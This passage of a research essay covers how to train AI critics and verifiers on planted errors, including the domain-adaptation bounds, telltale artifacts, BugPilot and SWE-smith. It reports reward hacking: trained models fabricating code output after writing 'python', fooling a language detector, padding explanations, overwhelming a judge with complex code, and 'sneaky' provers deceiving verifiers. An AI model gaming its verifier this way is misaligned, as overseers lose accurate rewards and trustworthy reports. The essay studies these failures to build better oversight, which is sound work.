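It is also a problem if a natural error type is very rare among the planted errors. If only 10 of 1,000 planted errors are omissions, each needs a weight of 10 to match the 10% share that omissions have among natural errors. Those ten examples then carry a tenth of the total weight, and any quirks they share are weighted up too. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) describes such cases as practical violations of overlap, even when every type formally has some chance of appearing. One compromise, which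 *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) studies, is to raise the weights to a power below 1. A power of ½, for example, reduces a weight of 10 to about 3.2. This makes training more stable but corrects less of the mismatch.

### What the domain adaptation bound allows

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one kind of data will work on another, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user. Their answer applies most directly to a critic that gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Call the planted training material S, for source, and natural work T, for target. Both contain correct work as well as errors. For a critic *h*, the bound is

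ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

The left side is the critic's error rate on natural work, which the developer cares about but usually can't measure easily. Training reduces the first term on the right, ε_S(*h*), which is the critic's error rate on the planted material.

The second term depends on the distance *d*(S, T). To find it, take any two critics that the training method could produce and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. The largest such gap, doubled, is *d*. The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates on S and T of whichever critic makes that sum smallest. If λ is large, no available critic does well on both, so there is little reason to expect success on planted errors to carry over. (When a developer estimates *d* from samples, the bound gains another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

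Ben-David and colleagues first derive a simpler bound from total variation distance, then object that this distance is too strict because it counts every difference between the two sets. Their *d* counts only differences that affect how often possible critics disagree with each other. A difference in the number of lines per statement, for example, adds nothing to *d* if no critic that training could produce would react to it. This formalizes the idea that a discriminator may rely on something harmless. It is less reassuring for a large language model, which could learn to react to almost anything.

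The actual error rate may be far below the bound. In the even-split example, counting only faulty work, the critic misses 18% of planted errors, ½ *d* is at most 0.4, and λ is 0 if some available critic could catch everything. The bound then allows the critic to miss up to 58% of natural errors. It actually misses about 10%, a lower rate than for planted errors, because most natural errors are easy slips. A large distance therefore leaves failure possible without causing it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes the terms of a closely related bound as together forming a sufficient condition for success, which leaves open that a critic could succeed without meeting it.

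The bound also can't show which of two training sets is better, since it only describes what happens to a given critic when it moves from one kind of work to another. It also counts all mistakes equally. The set with no omissions has a total variation distance of only 0.1 from natural errors, but that 0.1 consists entirely of the errors that are 20 times as harmful. Even when the errors match, the setting may not, and this problem may have affected the self-correctors in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*.

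### Perfect scores without the skill

Mismatched proportions did little harm in the slips example because the critic still had to find each error. A telltale sign removes that need. For example, a tool that plants errors in programs might, as a side effect, replace the spaces at the start of each line with tabs, while correct programs in the training set and all natural code keep their spaces.

A critic trained on this set can learn to report an error whenever it sees tabs. Such a critic has perfect recall and precision on new programs from the same tool but catches no errors in natural code. More training wouldn't help, because the tab rule already predicts every label and leaves almost no loss from which the critic could learn anything about programs.

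Suppose the developer also runs the correct programs through the tool, without planting errors in them. They come out with tabs too, so tabs no longer predict errors, and the critic has to read the code. A discriminator that uses only formatting now scores 50% instead of 100% at telling planted errors from correct work, but it still scores 100% at telling planted errors from natural ones. The training set is further from natural code than before, since all of it has tabs instead of half, but it is much better for training a critic.

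Tabs throughout a file are little help to a critic that has to explain the error, because they don't show what is wrong. A sign beside the changed line is a bigger problem because it shows the critic where to look, so the critic could learn to explain errors without learning to search for them.

A classifier can use some signs that a critic cannot. The length cue in Eslamloo and Roy's data works only when both versions are visible. When their classifiers were given one method at a time, the best of seven reached an AUROC of 0.61. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen faulty example higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance.) A capable model may not need the cue. On the 36 pairs without it, where the trained classifiers had failed, GPT-5.5 picked the faulty version 94% of the time without training on the data.

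### Removing telltale signs

The simplest remedy, as the tab example suggests, is to edit correct examples in the same way as faulty ones. People who plant bugs can use the same editor to make harmless changes to other programs, and a language model that plants errors can also rewrite some correct answers without adding any. The aim is for every trace of editing to appear equally often in faulty and correct work.

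*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) is an earlier attempt to deal with style. It describes a method for making planted hallucinations, false statements made up by a language model, match the style of correct text. Language models given only a few examples in the prompt scored slightly above chance at spotting them. Detectors trained on the planted examples did much better, and also worked on hallucinations from other generators, with other patterns and in other tasks. This makes it less likely that the detectors relied on a simple stylistic shortcut, though success on natural hallucinations would be stronger evidence than success on several planted sets.

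Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, used the same remedy to test whether a telltale sign did any harm. The data were multiple-choice questions made by removing a passage from a real document and having a model write wrong alternatives, so every right answer was original text and every wrong one was machine-written. A classifier that saw only surface statistics, such as how often rare words occurred, told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.56. Xin then made a control set by rewriting both the right and wrong options. In all ten code questions that Xin inspected, the wrong option was the right one with a single small change, such as "<" turned into ">". An ordinary paraphrase might have repaired it, so for code Xin changed only names, comments and formatting.

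Xin trained one small model on the original questions and another on the control set. To test whether either relied on the sign, Xin took test questions with rewritten options and put one original wrong option back. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the model trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the other. So a classifier could detect the sign, but there was no indication that training on data with the sign made the model rely on it more.

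This is weak evidence that such signs are harmless. Xin trained each model once, for only 60 steps, and the models' accuracy stayed between 19% and 30% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. Models that learned so little can't have learned much of a shortcut either. The test may also have been bad at detecting a shortcut, because the option Xin put back was machine-written, and a model that had learned to avoid machine-written text would have had no special reason to choose it.

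Another remedy changes the training objective instead of the data. Song, Haque and colleagues (2027), in *CIVER*, apply it to code review. (The paper dates from October 2026 and is intended for a conference in 2027.) In their system, an existing language model writes review comments, and a small network scores how likely each comment is to describe a real defect. During training, the network scores the same comment on the original program and on edited copies. Writing *s* for the score, three of the penalties are

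repair: max(0, *m* + *s*(repaired) − *s*(original))

unrelated edit: |*s*(edited elsewhere) − *s*(original)|

harmless rewrite: |*s*(rewritten) − *s*(original)|

The repair penalty is zero only if fixing the defect lowers the score by at least a chosen margin *m*. If the margin is 1 and a repair lowers the score from 2 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.5. The other two penalties apply whenever the score rises or falls after a change that leaves the defect in place, such as renaming variables or shifting lines. They therefore penalize a network for relying on variable names or line positions.

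The repair penalty is essential because a network could avoid the other two penalties by giving every version of a program the same score, without learning anything about defects. Consistent with this, a version of the network that relied on invariance alone reached an AUROC of 0.64, no better than an ordinary classifier, while the full system reached 0.67. In another comparison, the full system scored the faulty program above the repaired one in 84% of pairs. This fell to 71% without the penalty for unrelated edits, 51% without the one for harmless rewrites, and 38% without the one for repairs.

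The full method's advantage over simpler ones is less clear. Song and colleagues report accuracies between 77% and 89% on pairs of faulty and repaired programs, and in one comparison an ordinary classifier reached 85% against 88% for the full system. On a separate set of expert-checked review comments, their system reduced false alarms from 2.14 to 1.65 per proposed code change, while recall fell only slightly, from 58% to 57%.

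Song and colleagues didn't train a critic on planted errors, and their network only filters another model's comments. But planted errors suit this kind of training because the original work serves as the repaired copy. A developer could reward a critic for reporting the planted error and penalise it for making the same complaint about the original, then check that its verdict stays the same after harmless edits to both. This protects only against reliance on signs that those edits change. For example, a critic that relies on suspicious comments within the work will pass if none of the harmless edits in training change those comments.

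## Deciding which errors the critic has to catch

Before planting errors, a developer has to decide which errors the critic should catch. Targeting the errors that today's models make, in the same proportions, works fairly well for a critic that helps a human reviewer. It is less suitable for a critic that filters finished work, and it can fail badly when a critic supplies the reward for training another model, because the training changes which errors that model makes.

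### Helping a human reviewer

A critic that only writes comments for a person to read has little influence on which errors arise. Next month's errors will mostly resemble last month's, at least until a new model starts producing the work. Natural errors are therefore close to the right target, with extra weight for the kinds that do serious harm when missed.

It matters whether the natural errors come from people or from models. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced their code reviewer's thinking budget, its recall on known bugs fell faster in model-written code than in human-written code. Old bug reports on human-written code may therefore be a poor guide to a model's bugs.

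A well-matched sample can easily miss rare errors, even severe ones. An error that occurs in one code change in 100,000 would reach OpenAI's reviewer about once a day. If that error deletes customers' data, the developer can't wait for enough natural examples. To plant the error, someone only needs to know that it is possible.

A matched sample also leaves out errors that nobody has caught. The recall test Trębacz and colleagues used has the same gap. It covers only issues people had already identified, so it can't show whether any new findings are correct. Planted errors can include mistakes that almost no reader would spot, but only of kinds that someone has thought of.

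For this use, then, realism is worth paying for, with deliberate additions for severe and easily overlooked errors.

### Filtering finished work

A filter accepts or rejects answers, or picks the best of several. It changes which errors reach the user but leaves the model unchanged. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are correct, 30 contain an easy error that the critic catches 90% of the time, and 10 contain a hard error that it catches 20% of the time. If the critic raises no false alarms, 71 answers pass: the 60 correct ones, 3 with the easy error and 8 with the hard one. The hard error's share of all errors rises from a quarter before filtering to nearly three quarters afterwards.

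The problem is worse when a model keeps trying until an answer passes. Suppose that on a difficult problem, 2% of the model's answers are correct, 93% contain an error the critic always catches, and 5% contain an error it always misses. The critic's recall is 95%, yet only two in seven of the answers that pass are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers (programs or models that judge whether an answer is right), describes a similar theoretical result. The accuracy that filtering can reach depends on how the verifier performs at its strictest settings, which tests with few attempts can't predict.

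Current models are also weak at rejecting wrong work. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), two models accepted more than 95% of valid mathematical proofs but rejected only about 31% of invalid ones for reasons that agreed with the experts'. The best model did so for 55.8%.

A critic used as a filter therefore needs training on the model's real errors, but the mix of error types should be closer to the mix the critic misses than to the mix the model produces. One way to estimate the mix it misses is to check a sample of accepted answers by hand.

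### How reward makes a rare error common

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem and a verifier gives each one a reward *r*. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four passes and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its *A* is +1.73 and theirs is −0.58. These values are the same whether the passing answer is correct or contains an error the critic missed. Errors the critic catches become rarer, so correct answers and missed errors make up more of the next batch, where they earn reward again.

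On the difficult problem above, if training eliminates the answers the critic rejects and keeps the others in proportion, the model ends up correct 29% of the time and makes the error the critic misses 71% of the time. The model's average reward rises from 7% to 100%. The critic's recall falls from 95% to zero, although the critic hasn't changed.

Real training doesn't always keep the proportions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all the problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, though one run out of ten accounted for the increase. At a higher learning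 rate, it rose in all ten runs.

This happens because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem. A wrong answer that earns reward on one problem becomes more likely on the others too, and if the verifier rejects it there, training makes it less likely again. Mistakes are therefore dangerous when the verifier accepts them on almost every problem. In the same experiments, two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points.

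### Experiments with faulty verifiers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, gave verifiers specific faults and watched what models learned from them. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. The right answers were known, so the researchers could track true accuracy as well as reward. With an accurate verifier, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%. (The study calls a missed error a "false positive" and a false alarm a "false negative".)

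| Fault in the verifier | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

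Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 0.6% with the "python" fault, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault, and 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

The two words had different effects because models that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up its output. In further tests with three-word phrases, the result depended mainly on how often the model already used the phrase and on whether answers containing it tended to be correct.

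The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. When the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, perhaps because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

These verifiers were simple rules with artificial faults, and the researchers didn't train a critic. But similar things happen when language models are the judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that was susceptible to stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". During the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a test for AI agents, an agent in training learned to overwhelm the judge by inserting increasingly complex code into its outputs. A sample of errors from before training would probably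 have contained nothing like this.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Their evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

A developer can sometimes anticipate the errors that training will bring out. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Before training, they constructed good and bad explanations, including some padded with irrelevant reasons, and checked how several verifiers ranked them. One verifier ranked the worse explanation higher in about 21% of pairs because it did not account for padding. After 150 steps of training against that verifier, the model cited seven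 or eight features on average, including eight in one example where only three mattered. Its reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The researchers had predicted the padding. The size of the damage varied between setups, and the researchers used their constructed errors to test verifiers rather than to train them. Still, the experiment shows how an error that seems exaggerated today can be realistic for the model that training produces.

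### Prover-verifier games

Another way to find such errors is to train a model to make them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, earned reward for convincing a smaller verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

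The first verifier trained only on solutions from the original prover, so the errors it saw were all natural. Later verifiers started from the same weights and saw the same number of solutions, but some of their wrong ones came from provers trained to be convincing. These verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pre-training compute, no new attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. With a thousandth, some attacks still worked until the fourth round. This is fairly direct evidence that training on natural errors alone prepares a verifier poorly for supplying reward.

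The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, and Kirchner and colleagues suggested using it to plant errors for critics. They didn't try this, and their verifiers gave scores rather than critiques. People given 45 seconds per solution also did worse on the later errors, though the researchers warn that this pilot may have been flawed. Training went less well with a different reward, and the researchers suspected that the prover's two roles had developed distinct styles, which would have let the verifier tell them apart by style alone.

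Making solutions easy to check had also reduced the prover's accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) later addressed this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. This kept accuracy at 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method, and the sneaky model again needed longer to fool the second verifier.

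A critic that resists known tricks may still fall for new ones. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a stronger model argued for wrong answers to science questions and convinced a weaker one in 6.1% of runs, or 9.1% with a more strategic prompt. These figures cover only two strategies, so they don't show how often others would succeed.

### The case against worst-case errors

A developer who prepares for every error that could fool a critic may spend much of the budget on errors that no model makes. In the multiplication experiments, training suppressed wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only one problem. Egashira and colleagues found that rare phrases became less common if they tended to accompany wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a study in which researchers gave judges eight biases, two of which the models never exploited.

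Training on unusual errors can also make a model worse at handling ordinary ones. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write questions either normally or to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on a varied set of other tests. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) later found that adversarial data gave better results than ordinary data when collected over many rounds, especially when people were trying to fool a regularly updated model. Neither study trained critics, but together they suggest that a single batch of adversarial errors is a poor choice of training data for them.

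A critic trained on many strange errors may also start to flag errors in sound work. These false alarms matter most when people read the critic's comments, but they can also hurt training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, correcting a rule-based checker's false alarms raised the trained model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

An alternative is to keep collecting natural errors as the model changes. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that an agent's failures became subtler during training and that a frozen critic's advice became less useful, so they trained the agent and critic together. Updating the critic may be unnecessary for short runs. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a frozen critic still provided a useful reward in runs of up to 160 steps.

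*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a critic on fresh errors from the model it judges can work well. The researchers trained a proof verifier on model-written proofs that experts had scored. They used it to reward a proof-writing model, then retrained the verifier on that model's new proofs, concentrating on those that were hard to judge. The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The errors were natural, but the researchers selected them for difficulty instead of keeping them in the proportions in which the model made them.

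The fresh errors still need labels, however. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and had a model check the problems it reported. They counted a proof as correct if no run found a genuine problem. The labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a proof containing an error that every run missed would have entered the training data labelled correct. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from image generation, where updating a judge on its own labels only briefly restored its agreement with outside raters. The peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

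Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this difficulty is general. Suppose that in one case every answer the verifier accepts is correct, and in another some are wrong. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the training records will be identical, so no analysis of them can tell the cases apart. The developer needs some outside source of truth, which can come from checking a sample of accepted answers for errors the model already makes, or from planting errors it might learn to make, provided that someone thinks of them first.

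## Choosing how to produce errors and which kinds to include

Once a developer knows which errors the critic should catch, there are four common ways to produce them in code. Software can edit correct programs by rule, a language model can plant bugs on request, a developer can undo past fixes, or a model can make mistakes while trying to write working code. Errors from the last method are natural, even though the developer sets the task to get them.

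### What each method costs and records

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used all four methods on 128 Python projects to train agents that repair code. It ran the project's tests after each change and kept the bug only if a previously passing test failed. This produced 50,137 bugs for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. The costs below are *SWE-smith*'s cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that broke a test.

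| Method | Attempts that break a test | Cost per usable bug | What the developer knows | What tends to be unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by rule | 40% | Almost nothing | The exact change and its type | Small, local changes of a few listed kinds |
| Ask a model for a bug | 56% | 0.7 cents | The exact change and the model's explanation | Little variety, giveaway comments |
| Undo a past change | 34% | 16 cents | The human change, sometimes a bug report | Only mistakes that people noticed |
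| Have a model rewrite a function honestly | 35% | 11 cents | The original function and a failing test | Much of the changed code isn't wrong |

The 13 editing rules included removing a loop, swapping the two halves of an if/else, and changing a constant by one. Swapping the halves of an if/else broke a test in 49% of attempts, but reordering the methods of a class did so in under 2%. Nobody chose the mix of bugs in the final set, so it followed from these success rates, with 2,321 bugs from swapping if/else halves and 47 from reordering methods.

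Many rule-based edits are also trivial. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a paper on a system for producing repair tasks, gives the example of a flipped comparison, which passes the usual checks but teaches a model little. Such edits are easier to spot, too. In *RTLReviewBench*, twelve models reviewed the same hardware designs with bugs from two sources. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that a model had made while writing the design, but only 9 of 504 planted by rule.

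Asking a model for a bug takes little effort, and a critic could learn to imitate the explanation that comes with it. But the bugs tend to be alike. Yang, Lieret and colleagues suggested three kinds of bug in each request, drawn at random from a list of nine, and their spot checks still found mostly simple mix-ups of variables. The model also tended to add a comment pointing out the bug unless told not to. One way to get more variety is to take the choice of bug away from the model. *BugGen 2.0* (2026), a system that plants bugs in hardware designs, uses fixed procedures to spread bugs across a file and to steer the choice of type. Across five designs and three models, it covered 14 to 16 of its 16 types.

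Applying a past change in reverse usually failed because the surrounding code had since changed. Yang, Lieret and colleagues instead had a model rewrite each file to undo the change. In a check on 100 known bugs from the Django web framework, this recovered 92. Some of the results may not be mistakes, since undoing the addition of a feature just leaves the feature missing.

A model can also learn to plant new bugs from past fixes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, trained a small model on 13,407 reversed fixes from 688 projects, then used it to plant bugs in other projects. With 200 attempts per file, 88% of its usable changes were distinct, compared with 62% for a general model that was just prompted to write bugs. In another version, the trained model described the bug in words and a second model made the change without being told it was a bug. Three engineers compared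 these bugs with real ones, and in 61% of pairs they judged the generated bug more likely to occur in real development. Perfect imitations would score 50%, so the ratings measure how typical a bug looks rather than how well the whole set matches natural errors. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether training on the generated bugs makes a model better at repairing bugs.

Natural errors come with the least information about what went wrong. A failing test shows that something is wrong but not where or why, and outside code there may be no test. Yang and colleagues, who built the table-reading critic, labelled natural errors by giving a stronger model the correct answer along with each response. Of the labels they checked by hand, 92.67% were right. Failed repairs are another source of natural errors, and *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes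 turning these repairs into new bugs.

Keeping only bugs that break an existing test introduces its own bias, because it discards the bugs that tests miss. Yang, Lieret and colleagues point out that well-run projects rarely accept changes that fail existing tests, so the bugs left in natural code are mostly ones that the tests missed. In the web framework Flask, 267 planted bugs together broke 89% of the tests, while 11 natural bugs broke 7%, though much of that gap comes from the larger number of planted bugs.

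### BugPilot's accidental bugs

*BugPilot* is the main experiment on whether it helps for mistakes to be accidental. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 work as an agent in the same 128 projects, where it could edit files and run commands. In the FeatAdd method, they told it to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything, making related changes in at least two files. If a test failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. In BugInstruct, they told the same agent to plant a bug on purpose, subtle enough that finding it would take a debugger.

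The team compared both with bugs from SWE-smith and from R2E-Gym, a collection made by undoing human changes. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public projects, as the reference for natural bugs.

| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym | BugInstruct | FeatAdd | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.9% | 63.5% | 54.6% | 41.4% | 66.9% |
| Solved by GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.8% | 13.4% | 18.5% | 29.3% |
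| Average tokens in the patch | 598 | 353 | 435 | 4,376 | 394 |
| Average files changed | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

A language model sorted the bugs into ten types, such as faulty conditions and missing imports. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly faulty logic, while BugInstruct's were mostly errors in shared state or in copying data that the program later changes. FeatAdd's bugs were spread most evenly across the types, and their distribution resembled that of the two sets based on human changes.

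BugInstruct's narrow range may come from its prompt. All five bugs the prompt suggests involve shared or unexpectedly altered state, and the agent then produced bugs of that kind. BugInstruct is therefore a poor guide to the bugs that deliberate planting can produce. Two language models could barely tell the planted bugs in *WitnessGym* from historical ones, so deliberate bugs needn't look artificial.

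FeatAdd is the worst match for natural bugs in size. Its patches are about eleven times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified, so a classifier could probably tell the two sets apart by length alone. About half of the files in FeatAdd patches are new, and about half of the lines are documentation. The comparison is a little unfair, because a FeatAdd patch contains a whole feature while a SWE-bench Verified patch contains only the repair. For a critic that reviews agents' code changes, a whole feature with a mistake in it may be the more realistic example.

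To see which bugs made the best training material, the team first trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate 5,621 successful repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs. They then continued with about 1,200 further repairs from one source at a time. Before this second stage the model solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs. Afterwards it solved:

- 51.9% with FeatAdd
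- 50.7% with R2E-Gym
- 50.5% with SWE-smith
- 49.9% with BugInstruct

The abstract of *BugPilot* reports a 2% gain with half the data (1,200 bugs against 3,000), though the introduction gives the larger number as 2,300. But the comparison in the results section uses equal numbers, so it suggests that FeatAdd repairs are somewhat better examples, not that a developer needs only half as many.

The advantage is also small. On 500 problems, FeatAdd led BugInstruct by about ten and R2E-Gym by six, and the researchers give no margins of error. The gain didn't appear in a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, which fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same extra training on FeatAdd.

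### Realism, variety and difficulty rose together

Even if the gain is real, it can't be credited to realism alone. FeatAdd's bugs were accidental, but they were also more varied in type, harder for Claude and much larger than the deliberate bugs. And they were much harder for Claude than the natural bugs they were supposed to resemble.

Difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation. BugInstruct's bugs were harder than SWE-smith's for all three models tested, and harder than FeatAdd's for GPT-4o, yet training on them gave no gain. Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested difficulty more directly by training models on equal numbers of repairs at four levels of bug difficulty, as estimated by a model trained on people's judgements of how long a repair would take. From the easiest level to the hardest, the trained models solved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of SWE-bench Verified, with no clear trend.

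They also compared the production methods, training a small model on 507 repairs from each:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undo a past change | 9.2% (±1.7) |
| Rewrite a function honestly | 8.8% (±1.7) |
| Edit by rule | 8.6% (±1.8) |
| Ask a model for a bug | 5.7% (±1.5) |

Variety fits these results better than realism does. Random rule-based edits are highly artificial, yet they did almost as well as undone human changes. The requested bugs did worst and mostly repeated a single kind of mistake, although they were also rated the easiest.

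Variety of code may matter as well as variety of bugs. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compared training sets of 700 repairs each and got better results when the repairs came from more projects. In BugPilot's sample, FeatAdd's bugs came from 86 projects, while R2E-Gym's, which were made by undoing human changes, came from 10. That difference could account for some of FeatAdd's small lead over R2E-Gym.

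All these experiments trained repairers, which are told that there is a bug. FeatAdd's weak labels are a bigger problem for a critic. In one example in *BugPilot*, the agent had added a new data source to a library, and the test failed because its list of expected sources was out of date. In another, the test failed because the colour contrast of some text had improved. A repairer can still get some practice from making such tests pass, but a critic rewarded for reporting these changes as bugs would learn to raise false alarms. Someone would therefore have to check that each failing test reflects a real mistake.

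### Errors generated from logical rules

A developer can also generate a chosen set of error types instead of imitating natural errors. Chi and Wang (2026) did this for reasoning in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it is closer to a bug detector than to a critic that writes comments.

Their method starts with a chain of logical steps that a theorem prover has checked. Software picks a step in the middle and plants an error suited to the rule used there. For example, if the rule is that exactly one of two statements is true, and the first is false, then the second must be true. One type of planted error is to read "exactly one" as "both or neither" and conclude that the second is false.

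The software then recomputes the later steps as if the false conclusion were true. The prover checks that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and the software discards the example if it does. (Errors of structure, such as circular reasoning, get a different check.) Finally, a language model translates the correct and faulty chains into English, using the same story and names for both and avoiding words such as "wrong" or "unsupported" that would give the error away. The content is unnatural, but the first error is known, and it affects later steps much as it would in real reasoning.

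The final 20,000 examples contain eleven types of error. Misreadings of "exactly one" make up 36%, confusions of "and" with "or" 18%, and ignored conditions just under 10%. Four types of structural error, such as using a fact before establishing it, together make up about 21%. Chi and Wang adjusted these shares because some errors fit many more of their templates than others. They didn't measure how often models make each type of mistake.

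To test the result on natural errors, Chi and Wang had two language models write eight solutions to each of a range of logic problems and used the trained scorer to pick one. Compared with an untrained scorer, the trained scorer raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. With Qwen, it also beat taking the most common answer, which got 54.0%. With Llama, that comparison is unclear because the paper gives an average of 57.4% for the most common answer, but the seven scores it lists average 60.9%, which would put the most common answer ahead.

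The more demanding test was *ProcessBench*, where the errors are natural and the subject is mathematics rather than logic puzzles. Llama's average F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. These scores are low on a 100-point scale, and some of the gain may come from learning how to do the task at all. Still, training on plainly artificial errors improved Llama's scores on natural ones in another subject, and more training examples improved them further. That is hard to explain if a scorer learns only the patterns in its training set.

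### When to balance the types

Chi and Wang never compared their adjusted mix with an unadjusted one, so we can't tell from their results whether balancing helped. The main argument for balancing is that adding more common errors brings diminishing returns, so whether to balance depends on how many errors the developer can plant. Under the invented learning curves for slips and omissions, a critic trained on 100 planted errors in the natural 90/10 split would catch 33% of natural errors, compared with 21% for an even split. With 3,000, the natural split would reach 95% and the even split 99.7%.

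Balancing error types also makes sense when rare errors do much more harm than common ones, when the critic will be used to provide reward, or when the available error frequencies come from a generator's templates or a test filter.

The main risk of planting an error more often than it occurs naturally is false alarms. Suppose a suspicious-looking passage appears in every answer with a certain error and in 10% of answers without it. If 20% of the training answers contain the error, 71% of answers with such a passage have the error, and the critic learns to report it. If only 1% of natural answers contain the error, those reports are right 9% of the time. This matters most for errors that are hard to confirm, because a critic that can confirm an error by tracing the program relies less on how common the error is.

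How the developer divides errors into types also matters. Chi and Wang count two ways of misreading "exactly one" as separate types, so this logical relation gets over a third of the examples, though it probably accounts for few mistakes in ordinary mathematics. Merging the two types and balancing again would roughly halve its share. A developer who wants balance should therefore base the types on a sample of natural errors, add any serious types that the sample lacks, and then decide how many of each to plant.

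## When planted errors match natural ones and training still fails

A developer could try to plant the exact mistakes a model makes, digit for digit, not just the same types of error. David Wu, Shreyas Kapur, Anant Sahai and Stuart Russell came close to this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained models to correct their own mistakes, using an error generator that could produce almost every arithmetic mistake the models made. The models learned to correct the planted errors but often missed the natural ones, probably because the planted errors fell at random points in the work, while natural errors occur where a model already favors the wrong answer.

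### How the training worked

Wu and colleagues took the idea of training on planted mistakes from self-driving cars. A car trained only on good driving can drift to the edge of its lane and stay there, because it never learned how to steer back. Engineers can fix this by randomly shifting the camera's view during training and teaching the system to correct for the shift. The researchers hoped that planted mistakes would similarly teach models to recover from reasoning errors, with fewer resources than reinforcement learning requires.

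One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The other was Sudoku on a 4×4 grid, where each move had to fill a cell that had only one possible digit left. The team trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. In 80% of the training examples every step was correct. The other 20% contained one to four planted errors at random steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. With the steps written as equations, one example looks like this:

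```
1234 × 8 = 9872
1234 × 7 = 8638
1234 × 6 = 7404
1234 × 5 = 6170
9872 + 86380 = 106252      (planted error)
Ah! I made a mistake       (recognition)
9872 + 86380 = 96252       (correction)
96252 + 740400 = 836652
836652 + 6170000 = 7006652
```

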